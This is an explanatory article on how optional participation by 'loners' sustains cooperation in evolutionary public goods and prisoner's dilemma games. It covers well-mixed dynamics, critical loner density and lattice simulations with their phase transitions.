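# Loners and the maintenance of cooperation in spatial public goods and prisoner's dilemma games

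## Why loners can turn a population back towards cooperation

In a public goods game, players can pay into a common pool, which grows by a fixed factor before they share it equally. The group earns most if everyone pays, but each player earns more by holding back. Because of this conflict, called a social dilemma, defectors, who pay nothing, tend to displace cooperators, who pay. The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known version for two players. Some models add loners, who refuse to play and live on a small fixed income, and ask whether their presence can keep cooperators from disappearing.

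The argument for loners starts from a model without spatial structure. *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games* (Hauert, De Monte and colleagues, 2002) describes a large, well-mixed population, in which anyone may meet anyone. N individuals at a time are picked at random and invited to play a public goods game. Loners decline and receive a fixed income, σ. The remaining S players are cooperators, who each contribute 1 to a common pool, and defectors, who contribute nothing. The pool is multiplied by r and shared equally among all S participants. If only one player accepts, there is no game and that player also earns σ. Because r is between 1 and N and σ is between 0 and r − 1, a loner earns more than a member of a group made up only of defectors but less than a member of a group made up only of cooperators. Players choose their strategy before they know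 who else will take part. They remember nothing and cannot tell one another apart, which rules out reciprocity, punishment and partner choice as explanations for any cooperation.

Loners reduce the number of people who play, so an invitation to five people can result in a game between two. In a group of S players, a contribution of 1 adds r to the pool, and the contributor gets back r/S. With r = 3, a contributor in a group of five gets back 0.60, a net loss of 0.40. In a group of three the contributor breaks even, and in a group of two the contributor gains 0.50. Whenever S is smaller than r, a player earns more by contributing than by holding back, whatever the others do.

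A defector still earns more than a cooperator in the same small group. In a pair with r = 3, each receives 1.50 from the pool and only the cooperator has contributed, so the defector earns 1 more, as it would in a group of any size. Yet the defector would have earned 2 by contributing, so defecting lowered its own payoff.

### The cycle of three strategies

Hauert and colleagues use N = 5, r = 3 and σ = 1 in several of their illustrations. With these values, each member of a group of five cooperators earns 2. A defector who replaces one of them earns 2.40, because the four remaining contributions still produce 12, shared among five players. Defectors therefore spread among cooperators. Five defectors together earn nothing, which is less than the loner's 1, so loners spread among defectors. Once nearly everyone is a loner, the few players who still participate mostly find one partner or none.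 Two cooperators who meet earn 2 each, twice the loner's income, and cooperators spread again.

This rock-paper-scissors relation is called cyclic dominance. Hauert, Haiden and Sigmund (2004), in *The Dynamics of Public Goods*, remark that only its last step is hard to foresee. Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2001), in *Oscillations in Optional Public Good Games*, trace the set-up to Rousseau's stag hunt, where a hunter can help catch the stag, leave the work to others and still share the meal, or hunt a hare alone. Topaz (2026), in *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game*, a model of democratic backsliding that borrows from the loner game, reports that experimenters have since observed each step of the cycle among people by setting up the starting conditions for it.

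### Simpson's paradox

Hauert and colleagues use Simpson's paradox to explain why cooperators return even though a defector earns exactly 1 more than a cooperator in every mixed group. In this paradox, a difference that holds within every subgroup reverses when the subgroups are combined. Their example has two groups of ten players and r = 5. Group A has eight cooperators and two defectors, which gives a pool of 40, so each defector earns 4 and each cooperator 3. Group B has two cooperators and eight defectors, which gives a pool of 10, so each defector earns 1 and each cooperator nothing.

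Defectors earn 1 more than cooperators in both groups. But eight of the ten cooperators are in the rich group, and eight of the ten defectors are in the poor one. Cooperators average (8 × 3 + 2 × 0)/10 = 2.40, and defectors average (2 × 4 + 8 × 1)/10 = 1.60, so cooperation does better when the two strategies are compared across the whole population.

The example shows that the reversal is possible, but it assumes lopsided groups, and chance alone does not make groups of ten that lopsided. In random groups of ten with r = 5, a contributor recovers only half of the contribution, so defectors earn 0.50 more on average. Loners create the needed lopsidedness by making groups small, because in a small group a player's own contribution is a large part of what the group shares.

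Suppose, for example, that participants play in pairs, r = 3, and half of them are cooperators. A quarter of the pairs then consist of two cooperators, who earn 2 each. Half are mixed, with the cooperator earning 0.50 and the defector 1.50. The remaining quarter consist of two defectors, who earn nothing. Cooperators average 1.25 and defectors 0.75. Both are as likely to meet a cooperator as a defector, so the whole difference of 0.50 comes from the cooperator's own contribution of 1, which returns 1.50 to the cooperator.

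### The critical loner density

How many loners does this take? Let z be the loner density, the fraction of the population that are loners. Someone who accepts an invitation has N − 1 fellow invitees, and each of them is a loner with probability z. The chance that exactly S players take part, counting the one who has accepted, is

C(N−1, S−1) (1 − z)^(S−1) z^(N−S),

where C(N−1, S−1) is the number of ways to choose S − 1 people out of N − 1. In a group of S players, with S at least 2, a switch from cooperation to defection saves the cost of 1 and forfeits the return of r/S, for a gain of 1 − r/S. A player whom nobody joins earns σ under either strategy, so the switch then gains nothing. The defector's average advantage over the cooperator is therefore the sum of (1 − r/S) times the probability of S, for S from 2 to N.

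Two facts shorten the sum. The probabilities for S from 2 to N add up to 1 − z^(N−1). And because C(N−1, S−1)/S equals C(N, S)/N, the average of 1/S over all S from 1 to N is (1 − z^N)/(N(1 − z)), from which the term for a lone player, z^(N−1), has to come off. Collecting terms gives

F(z) = 1 + (r − 1) z^(N−1) − (r/N)(1 − z^N)/(1 − z).

Defectors earn more than cooperators when F(z) is positive and less when it is negative. F(z) depends only on r, N and the loner density, not on the loner's income σ or the mix of cooperators and defectors.

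With no loners, F(0) = 1 − r/N, which is positive because r is smaller than N, as in the ordinary social dilemma. When nearly everyone is a loner, almost every game is between two players, and F(z) is close to (N − 1)(1 − z)(1 − r/2), which is negative only if r exceeds 2. In their 2001 analysis, Hauert and colleagues prove that F has exactly one zero between 0 and 1 when r is above 2, and none when r is 2 or less. That zero is the critical loner density, above which cooperating yields a higher payoff than defecting and below which it yields a lower one.

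For N = 3, the critical loner density is (3 − r)/(2r − 3), which falls from 1 at r = 2 to 0 at r = 3. For N = 5 and r = 3, removing the factor (1 − z) from F(z) = 0 leaves 7z³ + 4z² + z − 2 = 0, whose solution is z ≈ 0.46. Defectors then earn 0.16 more than cooperators on average at a loner density of 0.30, and 0.18 less at 0.70. With N still at 5, the critical density is much higher when the pool is less productive, at about 0.66 for r = 2.5 against 0.20 for r = 4. It also rises with the number of players invited, from about 0.29 for N = 4 to 0.76 for N = 10 when r = 3.

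The switch comes when the average game is still a little larger than r players. At the critical density for N = 5 and r = 3, a participant who finds a game plays in a group of 3.26 on average. A contributor gains more in small groups than it loses in equally frequent large ones, because r/S rises steeply as S falls. *Generalized Social Dilemmas*, an analysis of games whose group size varies, reaches a similar result for public goods games without a threshold. It finds that more variation in group size, at the same average, helps cooperation, chiefly because cooperating raises a player's own payoff in the smaller groups.

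The formula does not depend on why people stay away. Ginsberg and Fu (2017), in *Evolution of Cooperation in Public Goods Games with Stochastic Opting-Out*, isolate the effect of group size by removing loners as a strategy. Every player in their model intends to take part but has a fixed probability of missing the game. They find that cooperation needs a lower r when players are absent more often. In a very large population, their condition becomes the same formula, solved for r. With N = 5, an absence rate of 46 per cent lowers the required r from 5 to 3.

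The comparison also shows why cooperators do not take over permanently when loners are present. In Ginsberg and Fu's model the absence rate is fixed, so if it is high enough, selection favours cooperators until they have taken over. Loners, however, can switch strategy. When cooperators do well, loners copy them and join the game, the groups grow, and the dilemma returns.

### What the loner's income changes

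The critical density is also the loner density at the population's interior equilibrium, the one mixture in which all three strategies earn the same. To find how the participants divide between cooperators and defectors, consider what an average participant earns. Each cooperator adds r to the pool and pays 1, a net gain of r − 1 for the group as a whole. If cooperators make up a fraction f of the participants, the average participant in a game earns (r − 1)f, and the size of the group makes no difference. Playing is as good as abstaining when (r − 1)f = σ, or

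f = σ/(r − 1).

A higher loner income σ thus leaves the equilibrium number of loners unchanged and raises the share of cooperators among those who play. At equilibrium, cooperation and defection must be equally profitable, and this condition determines the density of loners independently of σ. Playing must also be as profitable as staying out, and this condition determines the mix of participants. When σ rises, the game must therefore yield a higher payoff, which requires a larger share of cooperators.

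For N = 5, r = 3 and σ = 1, half the participants cooperate, and the population consists of about 46 per cent loners, 27 per cent cooperators and 27 per cent defectors. Lowering σ to 0.5 leaves loners at 46 per cent but changes the rest to 13 per cent cooperators and 40 per cent defectors. Raising σ to 1.5 gives 40 per cent cooperators and 13 per cent defectors, again with 46 per cent loners.

An increase in r has a less welcome effect. The table gives the equilibrium for N = 5 and σ = 1.

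| r | Loners | Cooperators | Defectors | Cooperators among participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 66% | 23% | 11% | 67% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% | 27% | 50% |
| 4 | 20% | 27% | 53% | 33% |
| 4.5 | 10% | 26% | 64% | 29% |

As r rises and the pool becomes more productive, more people join the game, but most of the newcomers are defectors. Cooperators' share of the whole population rises at first and then slowly falls, a pattern that Hauert (2003) also describes in *Volunteering in Public Goods games*, a guide to an interactive simulation of the model. Their share of participants falls throughout. These trends change only when r reaches N, because a contributor then gets back at least as much as they put in, even in a full group. A larger group size N raises the loner density without changing the ratio of cooperators to defectors, so fewer of both take part.

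### How the population moves

An equilibrium matters only if the population reaches it or stays near it, which depends on how players learn. Hauert and colleagues first assume that a player occasionally compares incomes with another player chosen at random. If the other earns more, the player copies the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. In a large population, this rule produces the replicator dynamics, in which each strategy grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population average.

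The replicator dynamics of the loner game reduce to changes in two quantities, the cooperators' share among participants, f, and the loner density. f rises when the loner density is above its critical value and falls when it is below. The loner density falls when f is above σ/(r − 1) and rises when f is below. With N = 5, r = 3 and σ = 1, the critical loner density is 46 per cent, and the threshold for f is reached when half the participants cooperate.

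When loners are the majority and most participants cooperate, the game yields a high payoff, so loners join it. As their share falls below 46 per cent, groups grow larger and defectors begin to increase relative to cooperators. Once defectors make up more than half of the participants, the average payoff from the game falls below σ and people leave. The share of loners rises above 46 per cent again, groups shrink, cooperators increase relative to defectors, and the population returns to its starting state.

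The 2001 analysis proves that the orbits are closed for every r above 2, so the population returns exactly to its starting mixture. The dynamics conserve a quantity fixed by that mixture, so the swings around the central equilibrium neither grow nor die away, and the population does not converge to it. Over a full cycle, all three strategies earn σ on average, the same as if everyone had been a loner throughout.

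When r is 2 or less, there is no critical density of loners, and f, the cooperators' share of participants, always falls. Cooperation can still increase briefly in a population of loners and a few cooperators, because for a while participating yields more than the loner's payoff σ. But defectors reduce the cooperators' share even during this increase, and everyone ends up a loner. Hauert and colleagues illustrate this case with r = 1.8, σ = 0.5 and N = 5.

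The closed orbits are easily disrupted, and the 2001 paper calls the dynamics "highly degenerate". According to Hauert's guide, chance pushes the orbits outwards in a finite population that follows the replicator rule, until only one strategy is left. Khatun, Shen and Tanimoto (2024), in *Optional participation only provides a narrow scope for sustaining cooperation*, derive the same expression for the defector's advantage, then change the game slightly by letting non-participants also add something to the public good. With a moderate addition, a stable mixture of the three strategies can replace the endless cycles.

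Other learning rules also change the long-run outcome. If players always copy a model who earns more than they do, the equilibrium can attract or repel, depending on r, N and σ. Hauert and colleagues simulated 5,000 individuals under this rule and found lasting, stable oscillations. Occasional errors or random changes of strategy made little difference.

Under best-reply learning, players know the composition of the population and occasionally switch to whichever strategy would currently earn the most. The oscillations then shrink and the population settles at the equilibrium, with all three strategies present. However, Hauert, Haiden and Sigmund found that a population starting with a large majority of defectors first switches entirely to loners and stays there until a random disturbance starts it moving towards the mixture. The turn back towards cooperation therefore doesn't depend on one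 theory of learning, but how players learn does affect whether cooperation then settles, cycles or dies out.

### Why the way back is slow

When players imitate each other, the step from loners back to cooperators is much slower than the rest of the cycle. A single cooperator in a population of loners has nobody to play with and earns σ, the same as the loners, so they have no reason to copy the cooperator. Topaz describes this as a proportional growth rate of zero for a rare cooperator.

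Suppose now that a small fraction x of the population are cooperators and the rest are loners. A cooperator finds a partner with a probability of about (N − 1)x, and gains r − 1 − σ over a loner when that happens. The cooperators' growth rate is the product of the two, so their number increases as

dx/dt ≈ (N − 1)(r − 1 − σ) x².

Rare cooperators among loners grow in proportion to the square of their frequency, so the time they need to become common depends strongly on their starting frequency. With N = 5, r = 3 and σ = 1, they need about 25 units of time if they start at 1 per cent and about 250 if they start at 0.1 per cent. Growth is exponential in the other steps of the cycle, so a tenfold smaller start adds much less time. It adds about 6 units for rare defectors among cooperators, who grow at a rate of 0.4, and about 2 units for rare loners among defectors, who grow at a rate of 1.

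A population on a wide orbit therefore spends most of its time with hardly anyone playing. The 2002 paper states that the average frequencies over time equal the equilibrium values, but the fuller 2001 analysis supports this only for the ratio of cooperators to defectors. The averages of the three frequencies depend on the starting point. In the 2001 numerical calculations, the average loner density moved from the critical value towards 1 as the orbits widened. The figure of 27 per cent cooperators for r = 3 and σ = 1 therefore applies to a population at or near its equilibrium, and a population that swings widely has fewer cooperators on average.

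### Why pairs always end with loners only

The prisoner's dilemma is the public goods game with N = 2. Hauert and Szabó (2003), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Public Goods Games in Different Geometries*, give the translation: with a contribution of 1, cooperation brings the partner a benefit of r/2 at a net cost to the cooperator of 1 − r/2. For this cost to be positive r has to be below 2, and below 2 there is no critical loner density. Setting N = 2 in the formula for the defector's advantage shows the same thing directly, since it reduces to

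F(z) = (1 − r/2)(1 − z),

which is positive at every loner density short of 1. Loners help in larger groups by making the game smaller. A game for two cannot become smaller and still be a game. A loner's refusal simply cancels it, so more loners mean fewer games, and each game that does take place is as much of a dilemma as before.

The three pairwise relations of the cycle still hold here. Defectors displace cooperators, loners displace defectors, and cooperators displace loners if no defectors are around. But cooperators do not gain on defectors in any mixture of the three, so once some defectors are present, the cooperators' share among participants can only fall. When it drops below σ/(r − 1), loners take over and cooperation does not recover.

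Szabó and Hauert (2002), in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games with optional participation*, confirmed this for a slightly different version of the game. Two cooperators each earn 1, a defector earns b against a cooperator, and a cooperator facing a defector earns nothing, as do two defectors facing each other. Defecting therefore earns b − 1 more than cooperating against a cooperator, and the same against a defector. With b = 1.5 and σ = 0.3, the well-mixed population ended up with only loners from every starting mixture, and changing these values did not alter the outcome. They also point out that at least two cooperators are needed to restart cooperation from that state.

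The same difficulty appears when absence evolves gradually. For two-player games, Ginsberg and Fu let small mutations change both how readily a player cooperates and how likely the player is to miss the game. Their analysis suggests that the population drifts towards complete defection and complete non-participation, and that cooperators who take part can then re-emerge only by chance. A higher absence rate slows the shift towards defection but does not reverse it.

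In *Game theory and physics*, Hauert and Szabó (2005) therefore restrict the well-mixed mechanism to groups of more than two. Neither σ nor the number of loners changes the sign of (1 − r/2)(1 − z). In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators can gain on defectors only if they meet other cooperators more often than they would by chance.

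## The case that loners protect cooperators on a lattice

A lattice is a regular grid on which each player occupies one site. Players there keep the same neighbours, play only with them and copy only them. A player who copies a neighbouring cooperator becomes one too, so cooperators cluster more than they would by chance, which doesn't happen in the well-mixed prisoner's dilemma. In a series of papers from 2002 to 2005, Christoph Hauert and György Szabó found that clustering alone sustains cooperators only when cooperation is productive enough. With loners on the lattice, cooperators survived in most of their models whenever full cooperation yielded more than a loner's payoff.

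### Three regimes in the public goods game

Szabó and Hauert (2002), in *Phase Transitions and Volunteering in Spatial Public Goods Games*, used square lattices with 400 to 2,000 sites on each side and joined the opposite edges, so that no player sits at a border. Each player has four neighbours and plays with them in a group of up to five. The loner's income σ is 1. At each step, a randomly chosen player compares its payoff with that of a random neighbour and copies the neighbour's strategy with probability

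1 / (1 + exp[(P − P′ + τ)/K]),

where P is the player's own payoff and P′ the neighbour's. K = 0.1 is the imitation noise, which governs how often players copy a neighbour who earns less, and τ = 0.1 is a small cost of switching. With these values, a player copies a neighbour who earns 0.50 more in 98 per cent of comparisons, and a neighbour who earns the same in 27 per cent. It copies one who earns 0.50 less about once in 400 comparisons.

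Below r = 2, only loners survive, because even in a group made up entirely of cooperators, each member earns r − 1, which is less than the loner's payoff of 1. Between r = 2 and r = 4.6005, cooperators, defectors and loners coexist. Above r = 4.6005, loners die out, leaving cooperators and defectors.

In the compulsory game, which has no loner option, cooperators on the same lattice die out unless r is above 4.526. A five-player game is a social dilemma for r between 1 and 5, so clustering alone sustains cooperation in about 12 per cent of that range, while clustering and loners together sustain it in 75 per cent. At r = 3, a lattice without loners fills up with defectors, who all earn nothing. With loners, cooperators persist at this value of r, and their share of the lattice varies little across the range in which the three strategies coexist.

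### How loners shield a cluster

Clusters of cooperators gain ground along straight borders and lose it at corners and ragged edges, as Szabó and Hauert note in their paper on the prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs of the five-player game show why. At r = 3, a cooperator on a straight border with defectors has three cooperating neighbours and one defecting neighbour, and earns 4 × 3/5 − 1 = 1.40. The defector opposite has one cooperating neighbour and earns 3/5 = 0.60, so the cooperators advance. But a single defector in the middle of a cluster earns 4 × 3/5 = 2.40, while the cooperators next to it earn 1.40. The defector's lead of 1 is the same at every r. Random copying keeps roughening the borders, and below r = 4.526 the defectors gain more at the rough places than they lose along the straight stretches.

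According to Hauert and Szabó, loners help cooperators in two ways. At the edge of a cooperative cluster, they occupy sites that defectors might otherwise hold. They also reduce the number of participants, which can make a group small enough for contributing to be worthwhile. Suppose a cooperator has one cooperating neighbour and three defecting ones. At r = 3 it earns 2 × 3/5 − 1 = 0.20. If two of the three defectors were loners, it would play in a group of three and earn 2 × 3/3 − 1 = 1.00.

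Cooperators also tend to spread into areas of loners, and loners into areas of defectors, at every r above 2. A cooperator whose only neighbours are loners and one or more other cooperators earns r − 1, however many cooperators there are, which is more than the loner's payoff σ whenever r is above 1 + σ. A defector whose only neighbours are loners and one or more other defectors earns nothing. This helps to explain why, with loners, cooperation on the lattice begins at the value of r where full cooperation starts to earn more than staying out.

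### Travelling waves

Together these movements produce waves. Defectors invade an area of cooperators. As the cooperators near them disappear, the defectors have mostly other defectors for neighbours and earn nothing, so loners replace them. Cooperators from elsewhere then retake the area from the loners. *The Physics of Loners*, a news article from the American Physical Society, describes waves of cooperators that lose members to defection on one side and gain converted loners on the other.

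At higher r the pattern can look different. In one simulation by Hauert and colleagues with r = 3.8, defectors surround clusters of cooperators, and loners surround the defectors. Occasionally some cooperators break through the ring of defectors, reach the loners and spread among them.

The waves also remove the slowest step of the well-mixed cycle, the return of a few cooperators among loners. On a lattice, an isolated cooperator still earns only σ, but once a neighbour copies it, the two can play together and earn r − 1 each. Usually cooperators don't have to start from so few, because on a large lattice some group of them already borders the loners.

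Each site cycles through cooperation, defection and abstention, but distant sites do so at different times. While defectors are gaining in one place, loners or cooperators are gaining in others, so the shares of the three strategies in the whole population hardly change. As a rough illustration, suppose that a lattice has 100 patches that cycle independently, and that the share of cooperators in each typically strays 30 percentage points from its average. The share across the whole lattice would then typically stray by only 3 points. *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games*, a 2014 review, contrasts the oscillations of well-mixed populations with the constant shares on lattices.

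According to Hauert, oscillations on a lattice are local and uncorrelated, so they cannot build into the widening swings that eliminate strategies in a finite well-mixed population. Links between distant players can synchronize the oscillations again.

Even so, Szabó and Hauert write in their public goods paper that volunteering is "incapable of stabilizing cooperation". The share of cooperators is steady, but defectors eventually invade every cluster of cooperators. In their account, volunteering stops defectors from taking over and keeps cooperators at substantial levels. More recent work looks for conditions that would stabilize cooperation. *Group-Level Imitation May Stabilize Cooperation* (2025) divides a population into two groups, draws the players for each public goods game from the whole population and makes imitation local. It reports that local imitation and voluntary participation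 together can foster evolutionary stability.

### Other lattices and other rules

In the full spatial public goods game, a player adds up its payoffs from five games, one centred on itself and one on each of its neighbours. Szabó and Hauert count only the game centred on the player, which speeds up the simulations and, by their account, changes the dynamics only slightly.

The lattice simulations that Hauert and colleagues published in *Science* in 2002 do not use this shortcut. Each player has eight neighbours, including the diagonal ones, and adds up its payoffs from nine games with up to nine players each. All players then update at the same time, copying a more successful neighbour with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. With σ = 1, cooperators survive only above an r of about 3.90 in the compulsory game, but at every r above 2 in the voluntary one. Loners die out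 near r = 4.17. The same three regimes therefore appear with full scoring, a larger neighbourhood and a different copying rule.

The imitation rule affects how much loners add. Hauert and colleagues also let every player copy the best performer in its neighbourhood with certainty. A cooperator on a straight border then collects 6r from its nine games and contributes 9, while the defector opposite collects 3r, so cooperators advance once r exceeds 3. In the compulsory game they therefore survive from about that value instead of 3.90. At r = 3.8 they do well on their own, and loners soon disappear. With probabilistic copying, cooperators at the same r would die out without loners.

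In the online tutorial *Public goods games*, Hauert (2005) used a lattice with eight neighbours per player and drew four of them at random for each game. Cooperators needed an r of about 3 to survive in the compulsory game. With loners added at σ = 1, cooperators survived above r = 2, and the loners died out at r = 3.01. Hauert and Szabó compared groups of five, seven and nine with σ = 0.8, using a honeycomb lattice with six neighbours per player for the groups of seven. Their players updated one at a time and never copied a neighbour who earned less. The table gives the values of r at which the outcome changes in each set of simulations.

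| Simulations | Group size | σ | Cooperators survive without loners above | Cooperators survive with loners above | Loners die out above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szabó and Hauert | 5 | 1 | 4.526 | 2 | 4.6005 |
| Hauert and colleagues | 9 | 1 | 3.90 | 2 | 4.17 |
| Hauert | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3.01 |
| Hauert and Szabó | 5 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Hauert and Szabó | 7 | 0.8 | 2.75 | 1.8 | 3.15 |
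| Hauert and Szabó | 9 | 0.8 | 3.265 | 2.03 | 3.7 |

With loners, the lowest r at which cooperators survive is at or near 1 + σ in every row. Without loners, it varies much more, from 2.4 to 4.526 even among groups of five. Loners therefore help most where the rules make it hard for clusters of cooperators to survive without them. For groups of five, loners lower the required r by about 2.5 in Szabó and Hauert's simulations but by only 0.6 in Hauert and Szabó's.

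Loners gain ground only from defectors, so they die out when clusters of cooperators leave too few defectors to displace. Loners therefore persist at every value of r where cooperators cannot survive without them, and over only a short range of r beyond that.

Hauert and Szabó conclude that larger groups tend to benefit more from the loner option, and that the honeycomb lattice benefits most. The second conclusion appears to rest on an error, because they list an advantage of 1.35 for groups of seven, but the thresholds they report, 2.75 and 1.8, differ by 0.95. With the advantage corrected to 0.95, the benefit rises with group size, from 0.6 to 0.95 to 1.235.

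All these thresholds come from simulation. Szabó and Hauert also tried pair approximation, which tracks how often each pair of strategies occurs side by side but neglects larger patterns. It reproduces the shares of the three strategies in the voluntary public goods game fairly well. But for the compulsory game it gives a cooperators' threshold of 2.694, compared with 4.526 in simulation, so it would greatly understate how much cooperators depend on loners.

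### The prisoner's dilemma

Loners can shrink a public goods game by refusing to join, but a prisoner's dilemma always has two players, so there loners can help cooperators only by replacing defectors. Szabó and Hauert tested this effect on a square lattice with σ = 0.3 and K = 0.1. They used the same payoffs as in their well-mixed version, but each player plays a separate game with each of its four neighbours and adds up the payoffs.

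When b, a defector's payoff against a cooperator, is below 1.0262, loners die out, leaving cooperators and defectors. Above that value, all three strategies coexist. At b = 1.5, where the well-mixed population ended up with only loners, a 600 by 600 lattice settled into steady shares of cooperators, defectors and loners.

Without loners, cooperators on this lattice survive only if the temptation to defect, b, is barely above the reward for mutual cooperation. Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki, in *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices*, measured the highest b that cooperators can withstand at different levels of noise, K. This threshold peaks when K is about 0.32 and falls towards 1 when noise is very low or very high. Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, give the peak as about 1.1 and report that cooperators can survive at any b when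 loners are present. Since b runs from 1 to 2 in this game, loners extend cooperation from at most about a tenth of the range to all of it.

Szabó and Fáth point out that the payoffs do not contain the rock-paper-scissors cycle. When a loner meets a cooperator, both earn σ, so any advantage comes from their other neighbours. With b = 1.5 and σ = 0.3, a cooperator on a straight border with loners earns 3 from its three cooperating neighbours and 0.30 from the loner, or 3.30. The loner opposite earns 1.20. A defector on such a border, with three defecting neighbours, earns only the 0.30 from the loner, and the loner displaces it. A single defector among cooperators earns 6, twice as much as each cooperator next to it.

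In Hauert and Szabó's 2005 version of the game, a cooperator pays a cost to give its partner a benefit, and the outcome depends on the ratio of the cost to the net benefit (benefit minus cost). With K = 0.1 and no loners, cooperators on the square lattice die out when the ratio exceeds 0.0211, so they survive only if the benefit is at least about 48 times the cost. With loners and σ = 0.3, cooperators survive at every ratio up to 1, where the benefit is only twice the cost. At a ratio of 0.4, where a lattice without loners would hold only defectors, the lattice with loners holds about 27 per cent cooperators, 23 per cent defectors and 50 per cent loners.

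These large gains depend on a low loner's income. In their 2003 paper, Hauert and Szabó also ran two-player games with σ = 0.8 on a square lattice with eight neighbours. When participation was compulsory, cooperators survived at r = 1.735 and above. With loners, nobody played below r = 1.8, because staying out gave a higher payoff than full cooperation. Between r = 1.735 and r = 1.8, the loner option therefore eliminated cooperators who would otherwise have survived. Hauert and Szabó expect loners to help only if σ is smaller than the compulsory game's survival threshold minus 1, here 0.735.

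Their results for larger groups support the view that loners do more on a lattice than make games smaller. With σ = 0.8, cooperators in groups of five and seven persisted from about r = 1.8, even though no density of loners gives cooperators an advantage over defectors in a well-mixed population when r is below 2. Cooperators also persisted on the lattice in the prisoner's dilemma.

### How loners and defectors disappear

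The limits of each regime behave like phase transitions in physics, where a gradual change in one quantity, such as temperature, alters the state of a whole system. Szabó and Hauert identify a directed percolation transition at r = 4.6005, where loners die out in the public goods game. The name comes from models of liquid seeping through porous material, but the loners' extinction is more like the end of an infection. Each infected site can infect its neighbours or recover, and once the last one has recovered, the infection cannot return. A strategy that spreads only by imitation also cannot return once it has died out, because no one is left to copy.

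Just below r = 4.6005, loners spread to neighbouring defectors like an infection, and cooperators displace the loners. In the compulsory game just above r = 4.526, it is cooperators that spread like an infection, in small colonies surrounded by defectors. Hauert describes how such clusters move at random, split, merge and vanish.

Close to the threshold, the share of loners is proportional to (4.6005 − r)^0.58. As r rises towards the threshold, the share falls continuously to zero, and increasingly steeply. Reducing the distance to the threshold by a factor of ten reduces the share by a factor of only 3.8. Random fluctuations also grow near the threshold, so the simulations need very large lattices.

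The exponent for the disappearance of cooperators is 0.55 in the compulsory public goods game and 0.57 in the compulsory prisoner's dilemma. Both agree within their margins of error with the value of 0.58 for directed percolation on a surface. Szabó and Hauert find this agreement remarkable because disappearing cooperators leave behind a uniform population of defectors, whereas disappearing loners leave a constantly changing mixture of cooperators and defectors. The common exponent is less informative than the thresholds about whether loners help. Hauert notes that minor changes to the updating rule generally shift the threshold but not the exponent.

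In a finite population, loners can also die out by chance at a somewhat lower r. According to EvoLudo, a website with simulations of these games, cooperators can often still survive against defectors then by clustering, but they make up a much smaller share of the population than they did with even a tiny fraction of loners present.

The transition near r = 2 resembles the one in the Ising model of a magnet, where each site of a grid points up or down and tends to line up with its neighbours. As the temperature falls towards a critical value, patches of sites pointing the same way grow. In the public goods game, cooperators and loners take the place of up and down. As r falls towards 2, each approaches half of the population, and their patches grow in inverse proportion to r − 2. The fluctuations in their shares grow with an exponent of 1.72, compared with 1.75 in the Ising model.

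Cooperators and loners are evenly matched because their payoffs are close. At r = 2.035, a cooperator whose only partners are other cooperators earns 1.035, and a loner earns 1. With the noise and switching cost that Szabó and Hauert use, a loner copies such a cooperator in 34 per cent of comparisons, and the cooperator copies the loner in 21 per cent. The border between the two strategies therefore moves back and forth, with only a weak drift in favour of the cooperators.

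A small number of defectors offset this drift. They form islands inside the cooperators' territory, loners displace them, and cooperators move in again. The defectors' share shrinks in proportion to r − 2, but its fluctuations do not shrink with it, so chance can easily eliminate them. If they die out, cooperators take over the entire lattice. Close to r = 2, the few remaining defectors therefore keep the loners from disappearing. Szabó and Hauert do not claim an exact match with the magnet. The multiplication factor r may correspond to an external magnetic field and the noise K to temperature, but the loner's income σ also affects the outcome and has no direct counterpart.

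### What the players earn

Cooperators can survive without the population earning more than it would by staying out. In the public goods simulations of Hauert and Szabó, the average payoff stayed very close to σ, the loner's payoff, as long as all three strategies were present. In the *Science* simulations, the average fell below σ at low r. The population still earns substantially more than in the compulsory game, because a lattice full of defectors earns nothing.

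Szabó and Hauert found better results in the prisoner's dilemma with σ = 0.3, where the average payoff was above the loner's income, although still far below what full cooperation would bring. Cooperators also earned considerably more than defectors on average, since many of them play mainly with one another. Defectors still persist because players compare themselves with a neighbour rather than with the population average, and at the irregular edge of a cluster, a defector often earns more than the cooperator next to it.

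## The case that the benefit of loners is narrow

Cooperators can persist in a population that earns no more than it would if nobody played. Hauert and colleagues raise this objection to their own model, and their title refers to Lewis Carroll's Red Queen, in whose country people have to keep running to stay in the same place.

Another objection is that standard models assume loners have a positive income and no direct effect on the people who play. When either assumption changes, cooperation often disappears.

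### Income in a well-mixed population

Under the replicator dynamics, the loners' share grows at the rate σ − P̄, where P̄ is the population's average income. Loners therefore become more common when P̄ is below σ and less common when it is above. Their share returns to its starting value after a full cycle, so growth and decline cancel out and P̄ must average σ over the cycle.

This argument does not depend on the multiplication factor r. With σ = 1, increasing r from 3 to 4.5 raises the payoff from full cooperation from 2 to 3.5, but the long-run average income stays at 1 because a more productive pool attracts more defectors until the gain is gone.

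In other well-mixed cases, the average payoff is also σ. The population either becomes all loners, as it does in the prisoner's dilemma or when r is 2 or less, or reaches the equilibrium where every strategy earns σ, as it does under best-reply learning.

How much this counts against loners depends on the comparison. In the compulsory game everyone defects and earns nothing, so the loner option raises income from 0 to σ. Hauert and colleagues stress that voluntary participation avoids the deadlock of mutual defection. But the gain is just the loner's outside income, so a population that had this income and no public goods game would be equally well off.

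### Income on a lattice

On a lattice, players compare themselves with a neighbour, so the loners' growth rate is no longer σ − P̄ and average income can be above or below σ. In Hauert and colleagues' lattice public goods game, with σ = 1, average income falls below σ at low r. They conclude that the population "would be better off without the opportunity to participate". In Szabó and Hauert's lattice prisoner's dilemma, with σ = 0.3, average income is above σ.

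Much of the difference comes from how the loner's income compares with the payoff from full cooperation. In a public goods game, participants earn more than loners only if f, the share of cooperators among them, exceeds σ/(r − 1). At σ = 1 and r = 2.2, one of the values at which Hauert and colleagues show travelling waves, more than five in six participants have to cooperate. Each participant earns only 0.20 more than a loner when everyone cooperates, but 1 less when everyone defects, so it takes five cooperators to offset one defector. At r = 4, participants earn the same as loners when one in three cooperates.

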